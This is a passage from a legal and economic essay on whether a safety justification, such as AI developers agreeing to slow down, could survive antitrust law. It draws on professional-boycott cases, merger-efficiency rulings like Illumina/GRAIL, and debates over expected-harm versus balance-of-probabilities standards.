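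In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, overturned that verdict. It thought the trial judge had let the jury weigh the doctors' good intentions against the loss of competition without telling it clearly which intentions counted. The judges distinguished three possible motives and held that two of them were no excuse. One was a desire for more money. The other was a desire to protect the public in general from chiropractors, however sincere and well informed. Doctors could ask legislatures to restrict chiropractic, but they could not use economic pressure against a licensed profession to protect people who were not their patients.

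Finally, the doctors might have been worried about the care of their own patients. The court was willing to let this motive count against a loss of competition, and it set out what became known as the patient care defense. The chiropractors first had to persuade the jury that Principle 3 and the boycott restricted competition. The burden of persuasion then passed to the doctors, who had to prove four things:

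1. They were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of each of their own patients.
2. That concern was objectively reasonable.
3. It was their dominant motive for adopting Principle 3 and for what they did to carry it out.
4. They could not have satisfied it adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

The court said this should be a heavy burden. The fourth part is especially demanding because, much like Article 101(3), it makes the defendant prove something that the ordinary rule of reason leaves to the plaintiff.

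The chiropractors dropped their claim for damages before the second trial, so Judge Susan Getzendanner decided the case without a jury in 1987. She found that the AMA had proved the first and third parts of the defence but not the second or fourth. The Seventh Circuit upheld her decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990).

Getzendanner had doubts about whether the AMA's concern was genuine, but she accepted that it was, partly because the AMA had attacked other unscientific treatments at the same time, including a supposed cancer cure called Krebiozen. She found that concern for scientific method was the AMA's main motive, although there was also evidence of economic motives.

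But she did not find the concern objectively reasonable. The Committee on Quackery had plenty of material suggesting that chiropractic was unscientific. It also had evidence that chiropractors did better than doctors with some problems, such as back injuries, but its members did not consider that evidence with open minds. The boycott lasted until 1980, and the AMA's own evidence suggested that some time before then it no longer had a reasonable basis for shunning the whole profession.

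Neither Getzendanner nor the appeals court decided whether chiropractic was scientific. That helps defendants, because they do not have to prove that the danger is real, only that their concern about it was reasonable and justified what they did. But they have to consider contrary evidence and reconsider their position as it accumulates.

The AMA also failed to prove that no milder measure would have worked. It presented no evidence about alternatives such as educating the public. Instead it argued that Principle 3 had hardly harmed chiropractors, which was difficult to believe because the AMA had set out to eliminate them.

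Besides the patient care defense, the AMA offered an ordinary procompetitive justification. Its economist, William Lynk, testified that patients cannot easily judge the quality of medical care, and that the boycott showed them which practitioners were scientific. Getzendanner rejected this as speculative because Lynk had neither carried out nor read any study of whether patients got that message. Lynk had also testified that nobody could study the benefit empirically, which the appeals court cited as further proof that the theory had no data behind it. A defendant who claims a benefit that cannot be measured should expect the same objection.

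The patient care defense may no longer exist. The chiropractors argued in 1990 that three later Supreme Court decisions, including Indiana Federation of Dentists, had implicitly rejected it. The Seventh Circuit conceded that those decisions might cast doubt on the defense but did not decide the question, because the AMA had lost anyway. Even if the defense survives, a federal court in California would not have to follow it.

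### Hilti and the rival nails

Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, makes nail guns that use an explosive cartridge to drive nails into hard materials such as concrete. It also sells the nails and cartridge strips. In the 1980s two smaller firms, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Their customers also needed cartridge strips, which Hilti made hard to get. For example, it refused to supply cartridges to dealers who might resell them to makers of rival nails.

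In December 1987 the European Commission decided that Hilti had abused a dominant position. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs* (Jacobs, 1993), an adviser's opinion for the EU's highest court, gives the fine as 6 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The case involved no agreement between rivals, and the Commission applied the separate rule against abuse by a single powerful firm, now Article 102. But Hilti offered the same sort of excuse that rivals do, saying that the other firms' nails were substandard and dangerous and that it had restricted its sales for that reason.

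Hilti had not acted as if it believed this. According to Quimbee's *Eurofix-Bauco v. Hilti*, a summary for law students, the company did not warn customers about the nails, write to its rivals about them or report them to any regulator.

Hilti's failure to go to the authorities became central in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), in which the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, upheld the Commission's decision. Hilti explained that official action would have hurt Eurofix and Bauco more than its own measures did. The judges did not accept this. If the British authorities had found the nails dangerous, they could have had users warned, and Eurofix and Bauco would have had no legitimate complaint. If the authorities had found nothing wrong, Hilti would have struggled to claim before the Commission and the court that the nails were dangerous.

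The court also gave a reason that did not depend on Hilti's sincerity. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, so a dominant firm did not have the task of removing from the market, on its own initiative, products that it considered dangerous, "rightly or wrongly". On this reasoning, Hilti would have lost even if the nails were as bad as it said. The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994, though it reviews the lower court's findings of fact only if that court has distorted the evidence.

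### Does *Professional Engineers* exclude all evidence of safety?

The 1978 decision is the biggest obstacle for an American defendant. On the broad reading, danger to the public is never relevant under the rule of reason. On the narrow reading, the Court rejected only the claim that competition itself is dangerous, and evidence about a particular hazard may still count.

Much of the opinion supports the broad reading. Stevens confined the inquiry to an agreement's effect on competition and left exceptions to Congress. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, did not join that part because he feared it went too far. He pointed out that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and might now be illegal. Blackmun would have struck down the engineers' ban because it was far too broad, and left open whether benefits other than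 competition can count. The Society now accepts the ruling. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) points out that the Supreme Court reaffirmed it in *Alston* and that exceptions are for Congress to make.

The narrow reading also has support in the text. Stevens summed up by rejecting any defence that treats "competition itself" as unreasonable, which is more limited than a ban on safety evidence. He approved the appeals court's suggestion that the Society could ask to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote he added that courts had upheld some marketing restraints meant to protect the public from harm. In one case he cited, a manufacturer had stopped a wholesaler from selling professional hairdressing products to the public.

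The narrow reading is better, but it gives defendants only limited help. According to the footnote, courts had upheld such restraints "provided that they have no anticompetitive effect" and that they were ancillary, meaning that they served some legitimate purpose of the seller's. (Stevens traced the idea to an English case of 1711, in which a man who sold his bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time.) Since a restraint with no anticompetitive effect hardly needs a justification, the footnote shows that courts will consider safety, but not that they will let it outweigh a real loss of competition.

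Suppose the two bakers agree that each will fit a fireproof hood over the oven. If somebody sued them, evidence about fires would help explain the rule, and customers could still buy bread at any hour. Suppose instead they agree to close at night because competing for night customers makes both of them run their ovens too hot. That is the engineers' argument, and on either reading an American court would probably refuse to consider it, however good the fire inspector's figures were. A court would probably also refuse to consider it from AI developers who say they must slow down together because racing makes them careless.

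The bakers could object that Stevens's reasoning fails when the people in danger are not the customers. He assumed that competition improves safety because buyers can choose among offers and will prefer the safer ones. Neighbours whose homes would burn and drivers on a badly designed bridge do not make that choice.

This objection is good economics but a weak argument to a trial judge, because the Court knew that unsafe bridges endanger people who did not hire the engineer. Stevens wrote about harm to "the public at large" and still held that judges could not protect the public by letting manufacturers restrain competition. A lower court would need some other ground for treating a case differently, and the opinion's reasoning does not depend on the size of the potential harm.

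In *Wilk*, the Seventh Circuit tried to base a safety defense on the doctor's duty to a particular patient. It therefore accepted concern for the defendants' own patients but not for the public at large. A defendant that relies on *Wilk* has to describe a catastrophe as a danger to its own customers, even though most of the victims would be other people.

### What a successful plea would need

Since all four pleas failed, one can only infer what would have succeeded. The decisions suggest that a defendant would need a sincere concern, objective grounds for it, a restraint no wider than the danger, and an explanation of why public authorities could not deal with that danger. An American defendant that met all four requirements could still lose under *Professional Engineers*. These requirements matter most if a court is willing to consider safety at all.

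Judges test sincerity mainly by looking at what defendants did when safety and profit conflicted. The engineers' society said that bidding endangered the public, but until 1968 it let its members bid for work abroad wherever local practice required it. Stevens mentioned this while declining to say whether the safety claim was true. One of the founders of the dentists' Federation had told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money". Defendants with mixed motives can still pass the test, as the AMA did, but sincerity alone does little for a defendant, since the AMA proved its good faith and still lost.

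Objective grounds are harder to supply. The dentists and the AMA's economist offered expert opinion without data, and it failed both times. Evidence of harm to patients, or a study, would have helped more. The engineers may have had the best evidence of the four, since the Court said they had amply documented why a client might reasonably care more about quality than price. That evidence did not help them, because it was a reason to let each client decide alone. No judge in these cases had to decide how to treat strong evidence of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

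All four restraints were also broader than the dangers that were supposed to justify them. Blackmun pointed out that the engineers' ban applied even when a client gave several engineers full details of the project before asking for prices, so they would have known what they were bidding on. The AMA shunned every chiropractor, including those who treated only back pain. Hilti already had a better model in its own contracts. The European Commission (1987) noted that Hilti's cartridge strip licences required Eurofix and Bauco to take all reasonable precautions to make the strips safe. Such a condition addresses the danger without shutting out the rival. The clause did not cover nails, but Hilti never showed why a similar one would not have worked for them.

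The last requirement may be the hardest, because government could have acted against the danger in all four cases. British authorities could have acted against unsafe nails. State legislatures could have restricted chiropractors but licensed them instead, eventually in all fifty states. The Indiana dentists even claimed to be upholding state law, which they said barred an insurer's clerks from evaluating X-rays. The Supreme Court answered that rivals may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is illegal. If a state wants private firms to restrain competition on its behalf, it has to supervise them actively.

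A defendant therefore cannot simply say that the authorities have done too little. American antitrust law protects competitors who lobby together for stricter rules, even rules that would reduce competition, so courts expect them to try that first. A company would have a stronger case if it could show that it had reported the danger, that no authority had the power to deal with it, or that none could act before the harm occurred. Amodei's request for legislation in November is the kind of step that Hilti never took. But the *Hilti* judgment relied on the existence of British safety laws, so it does not settle what a firm may do where no such laws exist. In the United States a judge could still reply, as Stevens did, that the companies should go to Congress.

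## How sure must a tribunal be about the future?

The engineers, the dentists, the doctors and Hilti all pleaded dangers that supposedly existed already, so judges could ask for evidence such as an injured patient or a faulty nail. Companies defending a coordinated slowdown would be pleading a future danger, and a court would have to predict whether it would occur. Competition authorities make predictions when they review mergers. They usually have to decide before two companies combine whether customers will be worse off, and the companies often reply that the merger will make something cheaper or better. Merger law therefore has the most detailed rules on how to prove a benefit that does not exist yet. A court judging an agreement between rivals need not follow those rules, but it would probably look at them because it has little other guidance.

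### Claimed benefits of mergers

Lawyers call the benefits of a merger "efficiencies". Under the two US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, an efficiency counts only if the companies could not get it without merging and can verify it with evidence that does not rest on their own subjective predictions. It must also keep competition from weakening, and do so within a short time. Courts usually simplify this last requirement and ask whether customers will get the benefit.

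The leading case, *FTC v. H.J. Heinz* (2001), concerned a baby food merger. In 2000 Gerber sold about 65% of the jarred baby food in the United States, and Heinz and Beech-Nut sold nearly all the rest. Heinz wanted to buy Beech-Nut for $185 million. Heinz had a modern factory with spare capacity, while Beech-Nut had better recipes and an old factory, so Heinz argued that together they could make good baby food cheaply enough to challenge Gerber. The trial judge accepted this argument, but the federal appeals court in Washington was not persuaded and called for a "rigorous analysis" to separate real efficiencies from speculation and promises. The 43% saving that had impressed the trial judge applied to only part of Beech-Nut's production costs and none of Heinz's. Heinz's lawyer also conceded that spending money could improve the taste of its baby food, so Heinz could presumably have spent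 some of the $185 million on better recipes.

In *United States v. Anthem* (2017) the same court rejected a much larger figure. Anthem and Cigna, two of the country's four national health insurers, wanted to merge. Anthem's economist predicted that the merger would save $2.4 billion a year in medical costs, mainly by giving Cigna's customers the lower rates that Anthem had negotiated with doctors and hospitals. Two of the three judges agreed with the trial judge that Anthem had not verified these savings or shown that they required a merger. An employer that wanted Anthem's rates could already buy insurance from Anthem. The two judges also doubted that efficiencies can ever justify an otherwise unlawful merger, because the Supreme Court wrote in 1967 that "possible economies" are no defence. The third judge, Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, thought the evidence clearly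 proved the savings. He expected employers to receive them, since most large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Illumina, GRAIL and ten thousand lives

The closest case to a claim about catastrophic risk concerns GRAIL, which makes a blood test called Galleri. The test looks for fragments of DNA that tumours shed, and can pick up signs of many cancers in people who feel well. Illumina makes the machines that read such fragments. It moved to buy GRAIL in September 2020 for $8 billion, according to BioSpace's *Illumina Loses Long Antitrust Battle, Readies to Divest GRAIL*. Several other companies were developing similar tests and had no real alternative to Illumina's machines. The FTC's staff feared that Illumina would charge these companies more or serve them worse once it owned their competitor.

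Illumina answered that the deal would save lives by getting the test to more people sooner. It said its resources and experience would help GRAIL win approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, and persuade insurers to pay. Dennis Carlton, the companies' economist, calculated that speeding this up by one year would save between 7,429 and 10,441 lives, which the companies valued at $37 billion or more. MedTech Dive reported that their lawyer told the commissioners the deal could save 10,000 lives in the United States.

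An administrative judge dismissed the staff's complaint in 2022 without ruling on any of this. The FTC's commissioners reversed him 4–0 in March 2023, in an opinion that Illumina (2023) attached to its petition for review. The opinion traces the number of lives to Illumina's claim that it could speed up approval by a year. Carlton used that figure but offered no view on whether Illumina could achieve it. Illumina relied on an executive, Phil Febbo, who testified that several improvements together would bring the test forward by "approximately at least one year". The companies never said how much of the year would come from regulators and how much from insurers, and they did not subtract the cost of taking staff off other work. GRAIL's former chief executive could offer only an "earnest judgment that it will help".

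The commissioners also doubted that GRAIL needed Illumina. Illumina had won the FDA's most demanding approval for only one test of this general type. That test did not use blood, and another company had sponsored its clinical study. GRAIL had enrolled more than ten times as many patients in its own studies. It could hire consultants or work with a partner, and it had already hired its chief commercial officer from Illumina. The commissioners therefore found no proof that the merger would save lives beyond those Galleri might save without it.

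That distinction would cause trouble for AI companies. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is similar in form to Febbo's year. An economist could multiply the claimed reduction in risk by the world's population and estimate that a very large number of lives would be saved, but the estimate would be no more reliable than the guess behind it. The companies would also have to show how much of the safety came from the agreement rather than from research they could have done without it.

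Illumina also said it would help GRAIL expand abroad. The commissioners cited *Philadelphia National Bank* and treated other countries as separate markets, so benefits there did not count. A court that followed them would leave out most of the people an AI slowdown might protect.

The commissioners also had a rival estimate from Fiona Scott Morton, the economist for the FTC's staff. She calculated that competition could save roughly 27,000 more lives than Illumina's extra year, if rivals could match Galleri's presence in the market and a better test raised the detection rate by 10 percent. In their written opinion, the commissioners scrutinized these two large assumptions far less than they did Febbo's testimony, but they did not base their decision on them. They rejected Illumina's figures because the company had not substantiated them, and in its announcement the FTC called the projections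 "vague, self-serving, and unsupported".

In *When Bad Antitrust Costs Lives* (2023), Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the agency, accused the commissioners of ignoring Illumina's ability to get regulatory approval for the test.

In *Illumina v. FTC* (December 2023) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected all but one part of Illumina's challenge. The judges asked whether substantial evidence supported the Commission's findings, a lenient test, and did not make their own estimate of how many lives the merger would save. The exception concerned Illumina's promise to keep supplying GRAIL's rivals on fair terms. The court held that Illumina had to show only that, with the promise in place, a substantial loss of competition was no longer likely. The Commission had required proof that the promise would fully restore the lost competition,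 so the court sent the case back.

The FTC never decided that remaining question. Illumina gave up its appeals and made GRAIL an independent public company again on 24 June 2024, according to the FTC's order dismissing the case that August. The European Commission had also ordered Illumina to sell GRAIL, but on 3 September the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission had never had jurisdiction over the deal. The ruling cancelled a €432 million fine (Illumina, 2024).

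Later evidence about Galleri is mixed. NHS-Galleri, a trial with more than 142,000 volunteers in England, missed its main goal in 2026. People who had the test were diagnosed with just as many stage 3 and 4 cancers combined as those who didn't, although they had at least 20% fewer stage 4 diagnoses in the second and third rounds of screening. The trial was too short to show whether screening prevents deaths, according to ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026). In September the FDA's advisers, whose advice it does not have to follow, voted six to four that the test is effective and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026).

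Abbott may still be right, because nobody knows how fast GRAIL would have moved under Illumina. But in 2023 no trial had shown that the test prevented deaths, so Scott Morton's figure of 27,000 deaths and Carlton's of 10,000 depended equally on an unproven benefit.

### What the other side has to prove

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the US merger statute, bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court read "may be" to mean that Congress cared about probabilities, not certainties. Later courts have required a reasonable probability of harm, and some have accepted an "appreciable danger". None has given a percentage. The government can often make most of its case with market shares alone, because the Supreme Court allows judges to presume that a merger is harmful if it makes a market much more concentrated. The court in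 *Heinz* relied heavily on that presumption.

It was not available against Illumina, which was buying a customer rather than a competitor. The Commission instead found that Illumina would be able to hold back GRAIL's rivals and would profit from doing so. It therefore found a reasonable likelihood of harm, even though the rivals' tests were still in development. The Commission did not have to show which rival would suffer, in what year, or by how much, whereas Illumina had to provide nearly all of that detail for its own prediction.

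The standard can be lower still when a dominant company attacks a young rival. In the 1990s Microsoft worked to keep Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java software from spreading, because programmers might have started to write for them instead of Windows. Microsoft objected that nobody had proved that either product would ever have displaced Windows. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) the appeals court agreed that nobody could prove it, but still ruled against Microsoft on this point. It asked whether excluding young threats is the kind of conduct that is "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to keeping a monopoly, and whether the browser and Java were reasonably seen as threats at the time. The judges reasoned that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to crush rivals earlier, before anyone could tell what those rivals might have become, and that the company that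 created the uncertainty should bear its consequences.

The court did limit the rule by requiring clearer proof of causation before it would break up Microsoft, and it threw out the trial judge's breakup order.

The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* would like to rely on this reasoning. They can't say which models they would have had by now if the four companies had kept racing, and they would argue that the companies' agreement is why they can't. That argument is fair, but *Microsoft* was a government case against a monopolist. Private plaintiffs seeking damages must prove that the violation injured them, and the Supreme Court has accepted weaker proof mainly for the amount of the loss.

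The logic of *Microsoft* does not extend to companies that defend a pause by arguing that it is reasonably capable of contributing to safety and that nobody can reconstruct the disaster it averted. That logic makes a wrongdoer bear the uncertainty it created, and the companies did nothing to make the risk of an AI catastrophe hard to measure.

### Are benefits held to a higher standard than harms?

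Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, argued in a 2014 dissent that the agency in practice required much firmer proof from merging companies that a merger would bring benefits than it required of itself that the merger would cause harm. Daniel Crane, a law professor at Michigan, had made a similar complaint in 2011. Predictions of a merger's benefits and harms are about the same market over the same years, and either can be wrong.

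Suppose a merger has a 40% chance of costing customers $10 million a year and, separately, a 40% chance of saving them $15 million a year. On average, customers gain $2 million a year. A judge who regards 40% as a reasonable probability of harm, but counts a benefit only if it is more likely than not, will still block the merger.

The usual reply is that the companies know their own costs and plans, while an outsider asked to disprove every claimed benefit would have to prove a negative. The Commission relied on this argument in Illumina's case and added that managers could otherwise defeat merger law by making large claims that no court could check. Companies also choose when to propose a deal and have strong reasons to be optimistic about it.

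This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the companies, but a weaker reason to demand more certainty from them than from the other side once they have disclosed what they know. It also covers only part of the case for a slowdown. AI developers know which models they would hold back, what their tests found and what their safety researchers would do with another six months, so a court could fairly ask for all of that in detail. They do not know the true probability of a catastrophe, and the plaintiffs' experts are about as well placed as theirs to estimate it. If the judge still rules against the companies for lack of proof on that question, the judge cannot justify the ruling by saying that they withheld information.

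The asymmetry is also smaller for agreements than for mergers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not contain the words "may be", and Carrier and Lemley's figures show that most plaintiffs fail to prove harm under the full rule of reason. If a court applies the per se rule, the full asymmetry returns, because the subscribers would have to predict hardly anything.

### Long chains and even odds in Europe

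European courts have considered more explicitly how predictions go wrong. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited the purchase of Sidel, a French maker of machines for plastic bottles, by Tetra Laval, which owns Tetra Pak and dominated carton packaging for drinks. The Commission predicted that dairies and juice makers would move from cartons to plastic, that Tetra would press its carton customers to choose Sidel's machines, and that Sidel would come to dominate its own market too. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) the Court of Justice upheld a judgment against the Commission, which had not properly supported its forecast of how fast plastic would spread. The Court explained that assessing this kind of merger means predicting far ahead, through chains of cause and effect that are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". The quality of the evidence matters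 more as those chains become longer and less clear.

That rule was for an authority predicting harm, but it would be strange to apply a softer one to companies predicting a benefit. A slowdown brings its benefit only if the companies keep their word, developers outside the agreement don't catch up, researchers learn something useful in the time, and the developers then use it. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is only a 41% chance that all four happen. The subscribers' argument has fewer steps, since the companies agreed to release models later and customers therefore got them later.

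The companies should not accept that framing, though. If they have to prove that the slowdown will work, 41% is too low. If they have to prove only that it lowers the risk, a 41% chance of halving the risk reduces the expected risk by about a fifth. The test in *GlaxoSmithKline* was whether an agreement makes an advantage possible, which gives some support to the second version. The companies would still need evidence for each 80% estimate.

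To block a merger, the European Commission has to show only that a significant loss of competition is more likely than not. The Court of Justice settled this in *Commission v CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P, 2023) and held that the same standard applies when the Commission clears a merger. Hutchison, which owned the British mobile network Three, wanted to buy its rival O2, which would have reduced the number of networks from four to three. The Commission blocked the deal in 2016. The EU's lower court annulled that decision in 2020 because the Commission had not shown a "strong probability" of serious harm, a test the Court of Justice found too strict.

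So in the EU harm must be more likely than not, while a lower probability may be enough under the US statute. But the Court of Justice left it to the companies to prove any savings they claim from a merger, much as they must for agreements under Article 101(3). It rejected the lower court's view that the Commission should assume in its calculations that mergers normally bring some savings.

The European Commission may be becoming more open to efficiency arguments. In spring 2026 it published draft merger guidelines with 15 pages on efficiencies, up from two, and proposed for the first time to count some benefits to society, according to Dechert's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal an Evolution in EU Merger Control* (2026). Weil (2026) expected few changes before the final text, due by the end of the year. The draft asks companies for a "theory of benefit" to match the theory of harm that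 the Commission has always had to supply. In *Efficiency Defence 2.0* (2026), Haanperä and Spahn see what looks like a more symmetric treatment of the two, but they are not sure that companies will find benefits any easier to prove. Cornerstone Research's *Merger Guidelines* (2026) also warns that the newly listed benefits, such as resilience, may be hard to prove. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Draft revised guidance on our approach to assessing merger efficiencies* (2026) would replace most of its existing text on benefits that strengthen rivalry. A slowdown reduces rivalry on purpose, so the Commission's draft would be more useful to its defenders, provided they had evidence to support their theory of benefit.

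## Can a small chance of an enormous harm count?

The main test for a predicted effect in merger law is whether it is likely enough to count, and its size gets less attention. That may matter little in a baby food merger, where the unlikely outcomes are not much bigger than the likely ones. But it greatly weakens a claim about catastrophe, because the size of the harm is the main reason to worry about something so improbable.

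### Two ways to decide the same merger

Suppose a merger has a 30% chance of costing consumers $1,000 million and a 70% chance of saving them $200 million. Under a threshold rule, an authority blocks a merger only if harm is more likely than not, so it clears this one and gives the 30% chance of harm no weight. Under an expected-harm rule, the authority multiplies each outcome by its probability. The expected loss is $300 million and the expected saving is $140 million, so consumers lose $160 million on average and the authority blocks the merger.

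The expected-harm rule is sometimes the more lenient of the two. Katz and Shelanski (2005), in *Merger Analysis and the Treatment of Uncertainty*, imagine a merger with a 60% chance of costing consumers $100 million and a 40% chance of benefiting them by $200 million. Under a threshold rule the authority blocks it, although consumers would gain $20 million on average.

*The balance of probabilities vs. the balance of harms in merger control* (Spiegel, 2025) works out when the two rules disagree. Under a threshold rule, the authority blocks a merger if the median effect on consumers (the outcome with as much probability above it as below) is negative, while under an expected-harm rule it does so if the mean effect is negative. In the 30/70 merger, the median is a gain of $200 million and the mean is a loss of $160 million, so only the expected-harm rule would block it. The expected-harm rule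 is stricter when a long tail of bad outcomes pulls the mean below the median, and more lenient when a long tail of good outcomes pulls the mean above it.

An agreement among AI developers to slow down would most probably make customers wait longer for better models and give them nothing in return, because no catastrophe was coming. There is a small chance that the delay would prevent a disaster. A court that asked only whether the agreement will probably leave people better off would therefore condemn it, however bad the disaster might have been. To defend the agreement, the companies need the court to consider how large the harm could be as well as how likely it is.

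Uncertainty alone is not a reason to discount a benefit. Katz and Shelanski show this with a simple demand curve. Suppose, for example, that buyers want 20 − *p* units at a price of *p*. Their surplus (what they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay) is then (20 − *p*)²/2, which is 50 at a price of 10. A 10% price rise cuts the surplus to 40.5 and a 10% price cut raises it to 60.5, so an even chance of either leaves buyers slightly better off on average, at 50.5. *Assessing Horizontal Mergers under Uncertain Efficiency Gains* similarly concludes that authorities have no theoretical basis for dismissing cost savings only because they are uncertain.

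People are usually risk-averse about catastrophes, giving them more weight than their average expected loss. Householders pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average, because losing the house would hurt so much. Katz and Shelanski would let an authority include the same risk aversion in its calculations, as long as it says so.

### The catastrophe or the risk reduction?

A threshold is much less of an obstacle to the companies if they have to prove only that the agreement reduces a risk, as with the bakers' fire. Suppose their experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.0% without the agreement and 0.8% with it. That evidence would fall far short if the companies had to prove that a catastrophe would happen without the agreement, but a judge could still find it more likely than not that the agreement lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

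Medicine routinely relies on proof that a treatment reduces a small risk. A trial can show that a drug cuts the chance of a heart attack from 1.0% to 0.8%, even though nearly all the patients would have avoided one without it. But detecting a difference that small takes about 70,000 patients. AI developers can't run a comparable trial because they have only one world to observe, so they would have to prove the reduction indirectly, by showing how a disaster might happen and what the agreement does to prevent it.

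A court that accepts the reduction still has to decide whether it is worth the cost. The bakers' sum started from a known loss, the $10 million that a fire would cost. A court that doesn't know the loss can turn the same sum around and ask how large it would have to be for the agreement to break even:

break-even loss = cost of the restraint ÷ risk reduction

If the slowdown costs customers $50 billion and lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, the break-even loss is $50 billion ÷ 0.002, or $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's annual economic output. The court then only has to decide whether the catastrophe would cause a loss above or below that amount, without putting an exact price on it.

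The risk reduction is the weak point in this calculation, because it depends partly on how big the risk was to begin with. Suppose technical evidence persuades the judge that the agreement removes a fifth of whatever risk there is. The break-even loss still varies a hundredfold over a range of starting risks that the experts' estimates easily cover:

| Risk without the agreement | Risk with it | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Break-even loss if the restraint costs $50 billion |
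|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2 | $2.5 trillion |
| 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 | $25 trillion |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02 | $250 trillion |

Whether that variation matters depends on what the companies mean by a catastrophe. Amodei's botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is too little to justify the agreement on any row of the table. Human extinction would probably be bad enough to justify it on all three. An expert who gives a probability of "catastrophe" therefore tells the court very little without defining the word. The companies also cannot multiply the probability of the smaller disaster, which is presumably higher, by the harm from the larger one.

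A threshold still applies when the companies have to prove a reduction in risk rather than a catastrophe. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the agreement lowers the risk by 0.2 points and a 40% chance that it does nothing. Under a threshold rule, the 0.2 points count as proved, and the break-even loss is $25 trillion. But the average reduction is only 0.12 points, which puts the break-even loss at about $42 trillion. If the probabilities were reversed, the companies would have proved nothing under the threshold rule and would lose. Yet the agreement would lower the risk by 0.08 points on average, which would justify it if a catastrophe cost more than $62.5 trillion.

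The agreement might also raise the risk, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead. A judge who weighted each outcome by its probability would have to subtract that expected harm from the agreement's expected benefit.

### Proposals to weigh size as well as likelihood

Katz and Shelanski argued in 2005 that American agencies and courts relied too much on cut-offs. They thought that agencies and courts tended, though not in every case, to settle on the single most likely outcome and treat the others as impossible. In their example, two drug companies want to merge. There is a 60% chance that the companies compete mainly with each other and could raise prices after merging. Separately, there is a 40% chance that the merger leads to a much cheaper way of making the medicine. An agency that counted only likely effects would predict a price rise, ignore the possible savings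 and go to court.

Katz and Shelanski then gave each combination a value in millions of dollars:

- higher prices and no cheaper process (36% likely): a loss of 80
- higher prices with the cheaper process (24%): a gain of 80
- no real price rise and no cheaper process (24%): a loss of 1
- no real price rise with the cheaper process (16%): a gain of 160

The average is a gain of $15.76 million. The example also assumes that if the merged company did gain power over prices, there would be a 50% chance of a new rival winning approval for a competing drug. That makes the rival only 30% likely overall, so the agency would probably have ignored it too. Counting it raises the average gain to $85.36 million. These values are made up, but the example shows how much an agency can miss by ignoring several possibilities that are each less likely than not.

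Frederick Beckner and Steven Salop had already applied decision theory to antitrust in *Decision Theory and Antitrust Rules* (1999). In their account, a judge must decide on incomplete information and can get more only at a cost. The judge starts from a presumption, hears more evidence if it is likely to be worth the expense, and then picks the ruling with the lower expected cost of error. Salop returned to presumptions and burdens of proof in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (2017). This line of work deals mainly with who should have to prove what, whereas Katz and Shelanski were more concerned with how to measure the effects. Kaplow (2024) found that the agencies' official protocols for merger decisions still conflict with basic prescriptions of decision analysis.

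Britain has come closest to adopting an expected-harm rule. In March 2019 a government panel chaired by the economist Jason Furman reported on competition in digital markets. One of its examples was Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, then a small photo-sharing service, for $1 billion. Britain's competition authority at the time cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation. The panel suspected that even a thorough investigation might not have stopped the deal, because the authority would have struggled to show that Instagram was more likely than not to grow into a rival to Facebook. Yet if Instagram would have become a rival, the deal could have harmed consumers greatly.

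The panel therefore proposed a "balance of harms" test for mergers that might remove a future competitor or damage innovation. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would consider the scale of each harm and benefit as well as its likelihood, and could block a merger that it expected to do more harm than good on average. The panel believed that this could only put more mergers at risk of being blocked. Spiegel disagrees, because in his examples the test blocks more mergers when the authority is unsure how strong a rival the target would have become, but fewer when it is unsure how much money the merger will save. He warns that both results depend on particular assumptions.

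The CMA did not want the new power. Eight days after the report came out, its chief executive at the time wrote to the government. In that letter, *Digital Competition Expert Panel recommendations*, Coscelli (2019) welcomed most of the panel's ideas but doubted that anyone could apply this test transparently and robustly, and called it a fundamental shift in merger policy. The CMA gave fuller reasons in 2020 in *The SMS regime*, its advice on mergers by the most powerful digital firms. It found the test attractive in theory, but applying it would mean putting numbers on every harm and benefit and on the chance of each, instead of judging varied evidence as a whole, as it does now. It also feared that companies could seldom prove that the benefits outweighed the harms, so that only mergers with clearly demonstrated benefits would be allowed. It recommended keeping the existing test for these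 firms and lowering the standard of proof.

The UK government consulted on a version of that in 2021. The change would have let the CMA block a merger by one of these firms if there was a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition. Many technology companies and lawyers objected that this would block too many mergers, while some supporters of reform would have preferred the balance of harms. The government then dropped the change, saying it didn't have enough evidence for it. In 2023 the UK told the OECD that its in-depth merger investigations still use the balance of probabilities.

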